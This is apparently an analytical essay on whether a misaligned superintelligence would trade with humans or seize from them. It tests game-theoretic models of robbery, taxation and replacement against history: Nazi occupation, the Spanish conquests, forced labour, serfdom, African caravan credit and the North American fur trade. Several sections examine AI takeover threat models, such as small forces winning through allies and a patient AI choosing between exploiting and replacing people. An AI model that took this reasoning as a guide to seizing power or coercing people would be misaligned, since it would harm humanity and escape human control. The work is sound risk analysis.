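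If that is right, being hard to govern was not enough to keep the French safe. They recovered their freedom because other powerful states defeated Germany. This supports optimists who think alliances and deterrence keep the peace, but it is little reassurance about a superintelligence that no coalition could defeat.

### The occupied East

In the Soviet Union, by contrast, Germany's leaders wanted land for German settlers and food for Germany and its army, and they regarded much of the population as surplus. Kay (2013) describes how, between the end of 1940 and June 1941, German planning staffs developed what historians call the Hunger Plan, a scheme to seize so much Soviet grain that tens of millions of people would die. Herbert Backe, the second most senior official in the food ministry, originated it. According to *The Hunger Plan*, a page on Zwangsarbeit in Berlin, a history site about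 forced labour, the aim was to avoid feeding the occupying forces from Germany.

Backe divided the Soviet Union into regions that grew more food than they consumed, above all Ukraine, and "deficit territories" that depended on them. Germany would take the surplus, and the people who had relied on it would starve. According to the minutes of a meeting on 2 May 1941, the participants expected tens of millions to die if Germany took what it needed. The planners treated these people mainly as consumers of grain and did not think their work was worth the food they ate.

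Historians disagree about how much the plan determined what followed. Arnold and Lübbers (2007), in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, accept that Backe worked out such ideas on Hitler's instructions, but they question how much a single set of minutes can prove and how far the army adopted the plan. They also show that German officials disagreed about economic policy. In March 1941, General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' war economy office, asked whether Germany should exploit the Soviet economy or cannibalise it. His office had faced the same choice in Poland, where Hitler at first wanted to impoverish the country and the office wanted to take over working factories.

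Hunger soon killed a vast number of people, though fewer than predicted in the minutes. By early 1942, about two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German captivity, mostly from hunger, disease and cold. Germany did not win as quickly as its leaders had expected, and the army needed more and more men. Klemann, in *The Economics of the Second World War*, reports that Germany's civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944. In 1942, Hitler put Fritz Sauckel in charge of recruiting labour from the occupied countries, and Sauckel's officials increasingly used force. German forces rounded up young people from cinemas, football matches and the streets. By 1944, 7.9 million foreigners were working in Germany, a fifth of its labour force, and far more of them came from Poland and the Soviet Union than from France.

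The change of policy suggests that people became safer from deliberate starvation when Germany needed their work. But that need seems not to have been enough to protect them earlier. Klemann writes that Germany was already desperate for labour when it attacked Poland in 1939, yet two years later its planners were still prepared to let millions of potential workers starve. They probably expected to win before the shortage became serious. A stronger side may therefore destroy people whose work it will later want if it misjudges how long it will need them.

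### Racial ideology and the value of work

Several other differences confound the comparison between East and West. Nazi officials ranked most Western Europeans as fellow Aryans and Slavs as inferior, and they would probably have treated the two differently even if their work had been equally valuable. The West also had more than double the East's output per head, and it saw little fighting between June 1940 and June 1944. In the East, armies moved back and forth, plundered for food and destroyed what they could not carry. All these differences made treatment in the East harsher, so the comparison cannot show how much of the harshness came from the lower value of people's work.

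Some narrower comparisons help a little. Nazi ideology also classed Czechs as Slavs, but Germany relied on Czech coal, steel and machinery, and Klemann treats the Czech lands as an exception to the pattern in the East. This fits the view that useful work brought some protection. The murder of the Jews is strong evidence that useful work could also fail to protect people, since Germany killed skilled Jewish workers during a severe labour shortage. Ideology and economic calculation could also support the same policy. *Dying Hungry* (2021) describes how pragmatists and fanatics in the Nazi government came to agree on food policy towards Jews.

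Politics also affected how much Germany took from countries it treated comparatively well. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute this difference to political factors. The value of people's work therefore did not fully determine how much of it they lost.

The evidence from both regions suggests that valued labour can protect people from being killed without protecting them from exploitation. Most French people survived because Germany wanted their economy to keep running, but for the same reason it took more than a third of their output. In the East, officials denied rations to people who did nothing useful for Germany, while those whose work it needed could live as forced labourers. AI that could do the same work more cheaply would remove this protection.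 People with no other protection would then be in much the same position as the inhabitants of Backe's deficit territories, whose food was worth more to Germany than their work.

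## The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru and the use of forced labour

Germany used millions of soldiers to conquer its neighbours, but in the sixteenth century two Spanish commanders overthrew the two largest states in the Americas, each with a few hundred Europeans and many thousands of local allies. Their conquests suggest that using force can take few resources, even for a side that looks weak by its numbers. They are also a test of whether people are safer when a conqueror needs their work, because the Spaniards had come for gold and silver and wanted the people they conquered to mine them.

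### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, recounts what followed. Cortés fought some of the peoples on his route and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He entered the capital as a guest, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and governed through him. In 1520, he left to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. The people of Tenochtitlan then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses and recovered in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Cortés attacked the capital in May 1521 with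 about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and the city fell in August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. The emperor, Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, agreed to a meeting. Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, took him hostage, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Some Inca generals helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco. A puppet emperor, Manco Inca, later escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

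The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the seizure of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Between 1506 and 1513, he took several of the most important, including the rich city-state of Malacca, but he failed to take Aden and so never closed the Red Sea route to Egypt. He had no help from plague or civil war. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers as well as local allies, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon.

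### Takeover with modest advantages

Kokotajlo argued against the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Some people defend this view by pointing out that China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot conquer the world. The Spanish conquerors won even though they began with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves.

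Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors' weapons, armour and ships were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He attributes the rest of the conquistadors' success to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for example, knew what Cortés had done, while Atahualpa did not.

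In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by winning battles and seeming like a better choice than rival rulers. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so a small force doesn't have to beat everyone at once. An AI might begin by advising one group of people against another and end up ruling both.

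This argument is about whether a small party can win, and it does not show that an AI would want to conquer anyone. It is relevant to C, the cost of force in the seize-or-trade test, because C falls sharply if the weaker side's own members do most of the fighting.

### Disease, allies and the choice of cases

Matthew Barnett, who also replied to Yudkowsky's essay, objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac around 1526 and then his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett added that Europeans conquered few African societies until the late nineteenth century, although many had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases.

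Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had won without an epidemic, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and allied with Tlaxcala. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies. Even if nine in ten people had died, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. In a population cut from ten million to one million, for instance, there would have been about 6,000 people for each of Pizarro's 168 men.

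Barnett answered that losing most of its people weakens a society by more than the drop in numbers, because its leaders are dead, many of the survivors are ill or nursing relatives, and crops rot in the fields. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the period. The order of events supports Kokotajlo on Cortés's first months in Mexico. Barnett's case is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic came before the conquest, and for the siege of Tenochtitlan, which began after smallpox had spread through the city.

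The gap in weapons may also have been wider than Kokotajlo thought. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay quoted a military historian who put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of farming societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. The historian thought that any one of horses, steel or disciplined formations would probably have been enough to win. Kokotajlo pointed out that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times. If the historian is right, the conquests are weaker evidence about takeover with a modest advantage. They would still be relevant to a superintelligence, whose advantage would be large by definition.

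Another commenter objected to treating the native peoples as a single side. Many were enemies of one another and looked for allies against whichever local power was strongest. Kokotajlo can accept this, because his account depends on such alliances, but it means that a more united population might have won. After the Aztecs fell, the Spaniards broke the treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, though Tlaxcala kept some privileges. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it grows stronger.

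Spanish control also came slowly. For years, the Spaniards ruled through local nobles and used the existing system to collect tribute. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk noted that the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. Kokotajlo answers that the important date is when the weaker side loses its last realistic chance to expel the invaders, which can be long before the invaders control daily life.

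Kokotajlo answers the charge that he picked only successes by arguing that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar case from the same period, and then found Afonso. However, Pizarro copied Cortés, so the three cases are not independent. Kokotajlo also estimated that between six and twelve expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and he was unsure how many attempts had failed elsewhere. He mentions Japan as one case that went the other way. It was well behind in weapons when American warships arrived in the 1850s, but it kept its independence, and its government had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese visitors.

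### The encomienda and the mita

The Spaniards needed miners to profit from silver, but few of them had come to the Americas to mine it. The Spanish Crown rewarded conquerors with encomiendas, which gave them the right to demand tribute and labour from particular native communities. In return, holders were obliged to protect the people and teach them Christianity. An encomienda did not include the communities' land.

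The Crown's New Laws of 1542 restricted the encomienda, but settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce them. Three decades later, another viceroy set up an even larger system of forced labour on the Crown's behalf.

The Spanish mita was a forced labour draft that supplied workers to the silver mines of Potosí, more than 4,000 metres up in what is now Bolivia. The Incas had used a labour draft of the same name for public works. According to Carpio and Guerrero (2021), in *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, the Spanish version ran from 1573 to 1812 and required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their men each year, mostly to Potosí. The first draft sent 13,400 men there. The men received between a third and a half of an ordinary labourer's wage. According to MIT News, the draft took 3 per cent of Peru's adult men each year.

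The mine owners valued this labour, but they had little reason to look after the labourers, because a new group would arrive the next year whatever had happened to the last one. Many men died on the journey or in the mines, and others escaped the draft by leaving their communities for good.

Colonial counts suggest that the mita area lost between 45 and 80 per cent of its male population. These figures are unreliable because local officials hid people from the state to keep their labour for themselves. Carpio and Guerrero used surnames instead, which Peruvians first received in mass baptisms after the conquest. A surname disappears from a district when everyone who has it dies or leaves. In 2011, districts just inside the old mita boundary had more than a third fewer surnames than similar districts just outside it. Carpio and Guerrero treat this as a lower bound on the fall in population,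 though the fall includes people who moved away.

Disease killed far more people across the Americas than forced labour did. In the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, Barnett cited estimates that it eventually killed 90 to 95 per cent of the native population, including 60 to 90 per cent of the Incas within a few years. He gave about 40 per cent for the Aztecs. Kokotajlo thought the immediate loss was closer to half. The epidemics made workers scarce, which in an ordinary market would let them demand higher pay, but the Spaniards drafted them. On Caribbean islands where the native population had collapsed, European colonists brought in enslaved Africans.

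### Free land and serfdom

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained why a shortage of workers can lead to slavery or serfdom. Suppose that good land is free and a family can grow 100 units of food a year on its own farm. No family will work for a landowner who pays less than 100, and a landowner who pays 100 has nothing left. But if the government forbids families to leave, and a family needs only 50 units to live, the landowner can take the other 50. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three.

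His main example is Russia, where peasants were free in 1550 and had become serfs a century later. The government was fighting long wars and paid many of its soldiers in land, which brought them no income without people to farm it. Peasants were leaving for newly conquered land along the Volga, and great lords were luring others away with offers of protection. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did.

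When workers are plentiful, landowners have no reason to own them. If the population grows until an extra worker adds only 50 units, competition for jobs pushes the wage down to 50. A free labourer then costs no more than a serf and is less trouble to manage. Domar expected landowners in such a society to let people go free, "provided they stay poor".

However, free land does not produce serfdom by itself. The northern United States had plenty of free land and became a region of family farms. Landowners also need a government that is willing and able to stop workers from leaving, and Domar admitted that his theory could not predict when they would have one.

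### East and west after the Black Death

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1346 and 1353, making land plentiful and workers scarce. Serfdom continued to decline in western Europe, but in eastern Europe lords imposed what historians call the second serfdom over the following centuries. On Domar's reasoning, we might have expected lords everywhere to tighten their hold on the peasants. Domar conceded that his hypothesis was of little use for explaining the English case, and suggested that English landowners were divided because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract other landowners' peasants. The historian Robert Brenner later used the contrast between east and west to criticise explanations based on population alone.

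*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains the difference by the alternatives workers had. In its model, an employer chooses an amount of coercion, g, called "guns", which includes armed guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favour the employer and anything else that makes it worse for a worker to refuse the job. A worker who refuses gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the outside option before any coercion. The employer has to offer a deal worth at least that much, so pay falls as g rises.

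The worker then chooses how hard to work. Effort, a, is the probability that the work succeeds, and the employer pays a wage only if it does. One more unit of guns therefore saves the employer one unit of pay with probability a. The employer adds guns until the cost of another unit equals this expected saving:

ηχ′(g) = a

Here χ′(g) is the rate at which the cost of coercion rises as the employer uses more of it, and η is a multiplier that depends on technology and the law. η would be high in a country where slavery is illegal. Employers who want more effort use more force. For example, if χ(g) = g²/2 and η = 0.1, the employer chooses g = 5 when effort is 0.5 and g = 8 when effort is 0.8.

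If the worker's product becomes more valuable, the employer wants more effort and so uses more guns. If the worker's outside option improves, effort becomes more expensive to obtain, so the employer settles for less effort and uses fewer guns. The worker ends up with ū − g, the value of the outside option minus the guns, so a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer. In a free labour market, by contrast, workers often share in the gains when their employer is more productive.

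A shortage of labour raises the value of what each worker produces, but it also raises the wages that runaways can earn elsewhere. Coercion increases if the value of the product rises by more than the outside option, and decreases if the outside option rises by more. Some invented figures show how the same plague could have opposite effects:

| | Value of a worker's product | What a runaway can earn | Difference |
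|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| After it, with few towns nearby | 130 | 50 | 80 |
| After it, with many towns nearby | 130 | 90 | 40 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the case in their model with many towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western demand for its grain made peasants' work more valuable to their lords. In the model, a runaway may also end up working for another coercive employer, so each lord who uses force worsens the prospects of every other lord's workers.

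Eastern and western Europe differed in many other ways, so this contrast is weak evidence for the model. *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) makes a closer comparison within Estonia, where plagues killed very different shares of the serfs on neighbouring manors. The plague of 1710 to 1712 killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population. Raster collected thousands of contracts that set out how many days serfs had to work for their lord in return for their land. Manors that lost more people demanded more work afterwards. After the last plague, a manor whose loss was one standard deviation larger demanded about 8 per cent more labour for the same land. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of the plague, the figure was about 20 per cent. The effect was stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives. Klein and Ogilvie also found that economic conditions, along with politics,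 helped to shape serfdom in Bohemia.

### If labour became cheap

*AGI & War* attributes the present peace to people being valuable and hard to control. At Potosí and on the Estonian manors, people were valuable but their rulers could control them, so the value of their work made coercion more attractive. Valuable work protects the weaker side only while the stronger side can take little of that value by force. Workers in rich countries today can change jobs, move away or go to court, and these options probably protect them at least as much as their productivity does.

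AI could weaken those options before it made human work worthless. Suppose AI had taken over most jobs but still needed people for a few, such as repairs in places robots could not reach. Those workers would produce something valuable and have few other employers to turn to. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, that combination leads to the most coercion. The workers would be safer if the law and its enforcement still deterred coercion.

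If AI could do all human work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, a superintelligence would have no economic reason to enslave anyone. The motive behind the mita and Germany's roundups of foreign workers would be gone. But the poor free labourers in Domar's account could still earn their food, and landowners still wanted to hire them. If people could no longer earn their food and also occupied land that the stronger side wanted, the stronger side would gain more by removing them, as settlers did to Native Americans in much of North America, than by ruling them.

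## Bandits and traders in West Central Africa, and a model of predatory AI

At Potosí, the stronger side stayed in one place and forced people to work. In West Central Africa in the later nineteenth century, the stronger side often passed through, which gave the weaker side a way to make trade more profitable than robbery. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) explains how this worked, and Thompson applies the same reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence.

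### Why villages kept little to steal

European merchants on the coast of Angola wanted ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from the interior, around the upper Zambezi and the Kasai. Middlemen fetched these goods in caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people but sometimes of thousands. A caravan was often stronger than the villages it visited. The middlemen were the only source of guns in the interior and seldom sold them to villagers. Most villages had no defences, and raiders could be back near the coast before anyone caught them. No government had authority over both sides. Refusing to trade with a caravan that had robbed them did not protect villagers, because the caravan could rob them again.

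Leeson describes the situation as a game in which the villagers move first. They decide how much to produce, and the caravan then decides whether to plunder, trade or stay at home. Here are some invented figures for the caravan's profit after travel costs, ranked as in his model:

| Caravan's choice | Village with full stores | Village with little in store |
|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 100 | 10 |
| Trade on the spot | 50 | 5 |
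| Stay at home | 20 | 20 |

If the villagers' stores are full, the caravan plunders them. The villagers foresee this and produce only what they need to live on, so the caravan stays at home. The villagers avoid being robbed, but both sides lose the gains from trade.

Credit solved this problem. The caravan paid in advance with things that villagers soon used up, such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco, and the villagers gathered the ivory or rubber afterwards, so there was none in the village to steal. In the example, the caravan can now earn 50 from a village with empty stores, but it has to wait for the goods. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, so a patient trader has a δ close to 1. The caravan prefers trading on credit to staying at home if 50δ is more than 20, that is, if δ is above 0.4.

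In the seize-or-trade test, R is the property a robber could take, and the villagers had made it very small. The caravan also had a reason to keep its debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them. Some villagers bargained from a strong position. The explorer Verney Lovett Cameron complained that people who already had plenty of cloth from the coast refused to sell or asked for more than his party could afford.

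Credit protected villages much less if their wealth was in livestock and slaves, which they could not leave ungathered in the forest. Suppose such a village has 30 worth of property that it cannot hide. A caravan will then trade on credit only if 50δ is more than 30, which means its δ must be above 0.6. Less patient caravans will plunder. If the property were worth 60, no caravan would trade.

Leeson argues that villages at risk of plunder made up some of their losses by demanding tribute before they would trade. In the example, a caravan with a δ of 0.9 values trade at 45 and plunder at 30, so it would pay up to 15 for permission to trade. Impatient caravans robbed the village and paid nothing, so the tribute came only from patient ones.

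### How good the evidence is

Leeson relies on reports by about 20 European travellers, many of them traders, others explorers or missionaries. Their reports are good evidence that credit and tribute were common, and that caravans also robbed people. But they give an outsider's view of why villagers stored little. The German traveller Paul Pogge wrote that people were reluctant to gather goods unless someone paid them first, and that traders then waited months or years for delivery. This fits Leeson's explanation, but hunters may also have wanted an advance because they could not afford a long hunt without one, and traders may have offered credit to win suppliers from competitors.

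The timing gives Leeson some support. Travellers rarely mentioned traders lending to villagers in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export, but mentioned it often in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. We would expect this if credit protected goods better than it protected people. But Leeson does not count how many caravans traded and how many plundered, so his evidence cannot show how much robbery credit prevented.

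His model also leaves out the effort of gathering the goods. It assumes that villagers who have received an advance will deliver, because otherwise the caravan will take what little they have. But if gathering the rubber takes months and the village has almost nothing in store, the villagers may do better to keep the cloth and lose their stores. Caravans probably needed a harsher threat. Leeson mentions in a footnote that a trader named Hassani took ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not repay.

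### Punishment and flight

Thompson's paper works through a series of games in which people have less and less power to resist. The first is the choice between buying and stealing zinc, in which the AI buys only if it expects punishment. Its payoffs are ranked

S > E > −P

where S stands for unpunished theft, E for trade and −P for punished theft. Suppose the theft costs people 10. If punishment would cost them 4, the AI buys the zinc. If punishment would cost them 15, perhaps because they would have to shut down a power grid they need themselves, the AI steals. Thompson accepts that people would put up with some theft, as societies put up with some crime because it would cost too much to prevent all of it.

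The AI in this game knows what will happen. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. A lower chance of success also makes conflict less attractive relative to cooperation, so such AIs are less dangerous than an analysis of very powerful ones would suggest. Both arguments are most reassuring about AIs that people could still stop.

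Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. To avoid this, the local AI can take a smaller amount each period, which Thompson calls skimming.

Suppose the AI can take 100 once and nothing afterwards, or 40 in every period. The 40 a period is worth

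40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

which is more than 100 if δ is above 0.6. With a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 400, four times as much as taking everything at once. In Thompson's model, the AI can still take a little in later periods after a large theft. If that amount were 10, the AI would need a δ above two thirds to prefer skimming.

This is a weaker result than the one Jones hoped for. In this game the AI never buys anything, because it always gains more by taking zinc than by trading for it. People survive and keep part of what they make only because the AI would lose future income by taking more.

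They also need somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes the rival AI will take less from them, for instance because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent. The local AI must be unable to stop them from leaving. Russian peasants lost the protection of being able to leave when they became serfs. An AI strong enough to ignore every punishment might also be able to close its borders. Thompson recognises that flight may be impossible, for example if the AIs collude, and assumes this in the next game.

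### The stationary bandit

The idea behind that game comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) tried to explain why most people under Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed them heavily, apparently preferred him to roving bandits, who robbed them and left. Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, whereas a "stationary bandit" who controls a territory will lose future income if people stop producing. He therefore takes only part of their output and keeps other robbers away. He may also pay for things like irrigation if they raise his revenue by more than they cost. Olson says that such a ruler has an encompassing interest in the territory, and compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle rather than to a wolf.

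It is still in the ruler's interest to take a great deal. Suppose people produce 100 units when untaxed, and 1 unit less for each percentage point of tax. A tax of 40 per cent raises 24 units, 50 per cent raises 25 and 60 per cent raises 24. A ruler who cares only about revenue will choose 50 per cent, which halves output and leaves people with a quarter of what they would have produced untaxed.

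In Thompson's version, a single AI rules people who can neither punish it nor leave. It compares taking everything now with taxing them forever, using the same calculation as for skimming. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It would then behave like a self-interested autocrat. If it enslaved people, it would give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that these increased what it could take from them.

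Several researchers have suggested that AIs with only short-term goals would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. But Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have the incentives of a roving bandit.

### What happens when a bandit loses its hold

Eastern Congo offers a test of Olson's theory. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, studied the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group descended from forces that took part in the 1994 genocide. By 2009 it controlled most villages in one Congolese chiefdom, where it collected taxes and ran courts. It was notorious for brutality elsewhere but rarely attacked these villages. In 2007 and 2008 it took about $500 a year from each village in poll taxes and about $83 by pillage.

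In 2009 about 30,000 Congolese and United Nations troops drove the FDLR out of the villages but could not defeat it. The group moved to a nearby forest and began to raid the people it had taxed. Its pillaging operations in those villages rose by 350 per cent but did not change elsewhere in the sample. Henn and colleagues concluded that the raids were neither retaliation nor a result of fighting with the army. The sample included only 18 of the villages the group had ruled, all in one chiefdom, so other armed groups might behave differently. But the change fits Olson's theory well, since the group treated the same people much worse once it could no longer count on taxing them.

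Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that plunder did not increase in this way when the government negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them. However, negotiation damaged the government's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2020) gives Olson further support. When demand rose for coltan, a bulky mineral that miners cannot hide, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. People were better off with a stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army than without one.

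The FDLR's behaviour suggests that Thompson's argument about patience is incomplete. A long-lived AI may still have a short time horizon if it expects to lose control. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95 and it has a 40 per cent chance of losing its territory for good in each period. A payoff in the next period is then worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 of the same payoff today. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so the AI would take everything at once. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the figure would be about 0.86, and the AI would tax people instead.

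Two of the protections in Thompson's paper may therefore work against each other. Rival AIs give people somewhere to flee, but they may also make each AI less certain of keeping its territory. Olson notes that war shortens a ruler's time horizon in this way. Human attempts to regain control could have the same effect if they threatened the AI but were too weak to stop it.

Thompson also suggests that an AI might commit to a fixed tax or a limit on what it takes, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. Olson doubts such promises from human autocrats because no court can enforce them. He writes that there is no example in history of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected property and contracts.

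### Refusing to produce

Thompson's last game is again based on the African caravans. The AI has only one chance to take zinc from people, perhaps because many other AIs have claims to the same territory, so it has no long-term interest in their output. People respond by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can steal this small amount, ignore the people, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later.

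Thompson assumes that when people have so little, the AI gains more from ignoring them than from robbing them, since it could use the energy and computing power elsewhere. If ignoring them is worth 40 to the AI and trade is worth 50, it will pay in advance as long as its discount factor is at least 0.8. Otherwise, it will leave them alone and they will remain poor.

By the paper's own payoffs, a patient AI with only one opportunity pays people for their zinc, while a patient permanent ruler taxes them and gives them nothing in return. Yet Thompson describes people as worse off in the first case. The payoffs come out this way mainly because people can refuse to produce in one game but have no choices in the other.

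Refusal is useful only if the stronger side cannot force people to work. In the 1890s, in the Congo Free State, which bordered Angola, the agents of King Leopold II of Belgium and the companies he licensed wanted wild rubber, as the caravans did. They posted armed guards in villages and held women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, so leaving it in the forest did not protect the villagers.

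Thompson concludes that full predation occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is too impatient to preserve their future output.

### Patience and replacement

All these games assume that people make something the AI wants, and that getting it without them would take at least as many resources. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, since the AI's computing power might be more useful for something else, such as interstellar engineering.

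But in the games, the AI cannot remove people and put machines on their land. If it could, patience could make it more dangerous. Suppose taxing people still yields 40 a period, while machines on the same land would yield 60 after running costs. Replacing the people has a one-time cost, which includes building the machines and overcoming any resistance. The extra 20 a period is worth 20 / (1 − δ), which is larger for a more patient AI, and the AI gains from replacement if the cost is lower than that.

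| Discount factor | Value of taxing people for ever | Value of using machines for ever | Highest replacement cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

If replacement costs 500, an AI with a discount factor below 0.6 will take everything at once, as before. Between 0.6 and 0.96, it will tax people and keep them alive. Above 0.96, the extra income from machines is worth more than 500, so the AI will replace people. A long life, which Thompson expects to restrain a superintelligence, would then give it a reason to get rid of people. But if machines yielded only 30 a period, the AI would keep people no matter how patient it was.

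Olson's rancher faces the same choice. He looks after his cattle because they are profitable, but he will sell the herd and plough up the pasture if growing wheat there would earn him enough extra. Olson also says his theory predicts no stationary bandits among hunter-gatherers. They had little reason to subjugate other groups or keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. An AI that could replace human labour cheaply would likewise have little reason to subjugate people, though it might still want their land.

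That is a problem for the strategy of refusing to produce. People can keep their stores of zinc low, but the land they live on, like the livestock in Leeson's villages, remains available to take. Thompson assumes that robbing poor people is not worth the trouble. This is reasonable if they have only a little zinc, but much less so if the AI can put their land to better use.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might bargain with it to pollute less, but they would have to offer something it wanted and could not just take. They could offer a promise of future labor, which would be hard to steal, but an AI that needed nothing from people would have little use for it.

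The best reply on Thompson's behalf is that machines also have other uses. Suppose the machines that would yield 60 on people's land could yield 70 somewhere else. The AI would do better to put them there and keep taxing people, for a total of 110. This would remain true until it had enough machines for all the better uses. People might therefore be safe for a long time if machines were scarce and good sites for them were plentiful. They would be in more danger once the AI could build machines cheaply and began to run short of land or energy.

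An AI might also depend at first on power stations and chip factories run by people, and it would badly damage its own supplies if it replaced those people too soon. If it was unsure whether its machines could do all the necessary work, it would lose only 20 a period by keeping people while it found out. If it replaced them and was wrong, it might be unable to undo the mistake.

Thompson mainly argues against the belief that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity simply because it was strong enough to. The games are a good answer to that belief because they show that a strong, selfish AI could still gain from keeping people productive. Anyone who expects a patient AI to destroy people for its own gain must also argue that it could replace their output at a low enough cost, which depends on how much human work AI can take over.

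## Buying and seizing land in North America

Settlers in North America could remove the people who lived on a piece of land and work it themselves, an option that Thompson's games leave out. But many of the first Europeans to travel far inland had no reason to do this, because they had come for furs and needed Native people to supply them. Native hunters knew where the beaver were and how to travel in winter. Native women dressed the skins, made snowshoes and often worked as interpreters. A trading company could have shipped in its own trappers, but they would have cost more and known the country less well.

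In the seize-or-trade test, a fur trader had little to seize and much to gain from trade. The land was useful only while it remained forest with hunters living on it, so R, the value of the property, was small. Nobody could easily supervise hunters scattered over hundreds of miles, so e, the share of their work that force could capture, was small too.

On the Bay of Fundy, the Acadians, who were French colonists, lived beside the Mi'kmaq from the seventeenth century until the British expelled the Acadians in 1755. Cosh's *When Acadians and Mik'maq coexisted in a state of peaceful anarchy* reports that the Mi'kmaq traded furs for food and European goods, that the two peoples intermarried, and that there is no record of violence between them. Cosh argues that they stayed at peace because neither had a higher government to bear the burden of a war. *Trade or raid*, the study behind this account,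 adds that both made decisions by consensus, so a few people who stood to gain from a raid could not easily commit everyone else to it. The Acadians also farmed mainly on drained salt marsh and took little of the Mi'kmaq's hunting ground, which may have mattered just as much.

Most settlers came to farm. They cleared the forest and drove off the game, and they had little need for hunters. The settler population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. The shift to farming came later in western Canada. *The Political Economy of Indian Health and Disease in the Canadian Northwest* describes how Canada acquired the region after a long period of fur trading and used treaties to open it to agriculture.

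The fur trade also gave governments a way to obtain land. In a private letter of 1803, President Thomas Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native people run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay what they owed. Native people who had come to rely on trade for guns, cloth and metal tools were in a weaker position when buyers stopped wanting furs.

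### The raid-or-trade model

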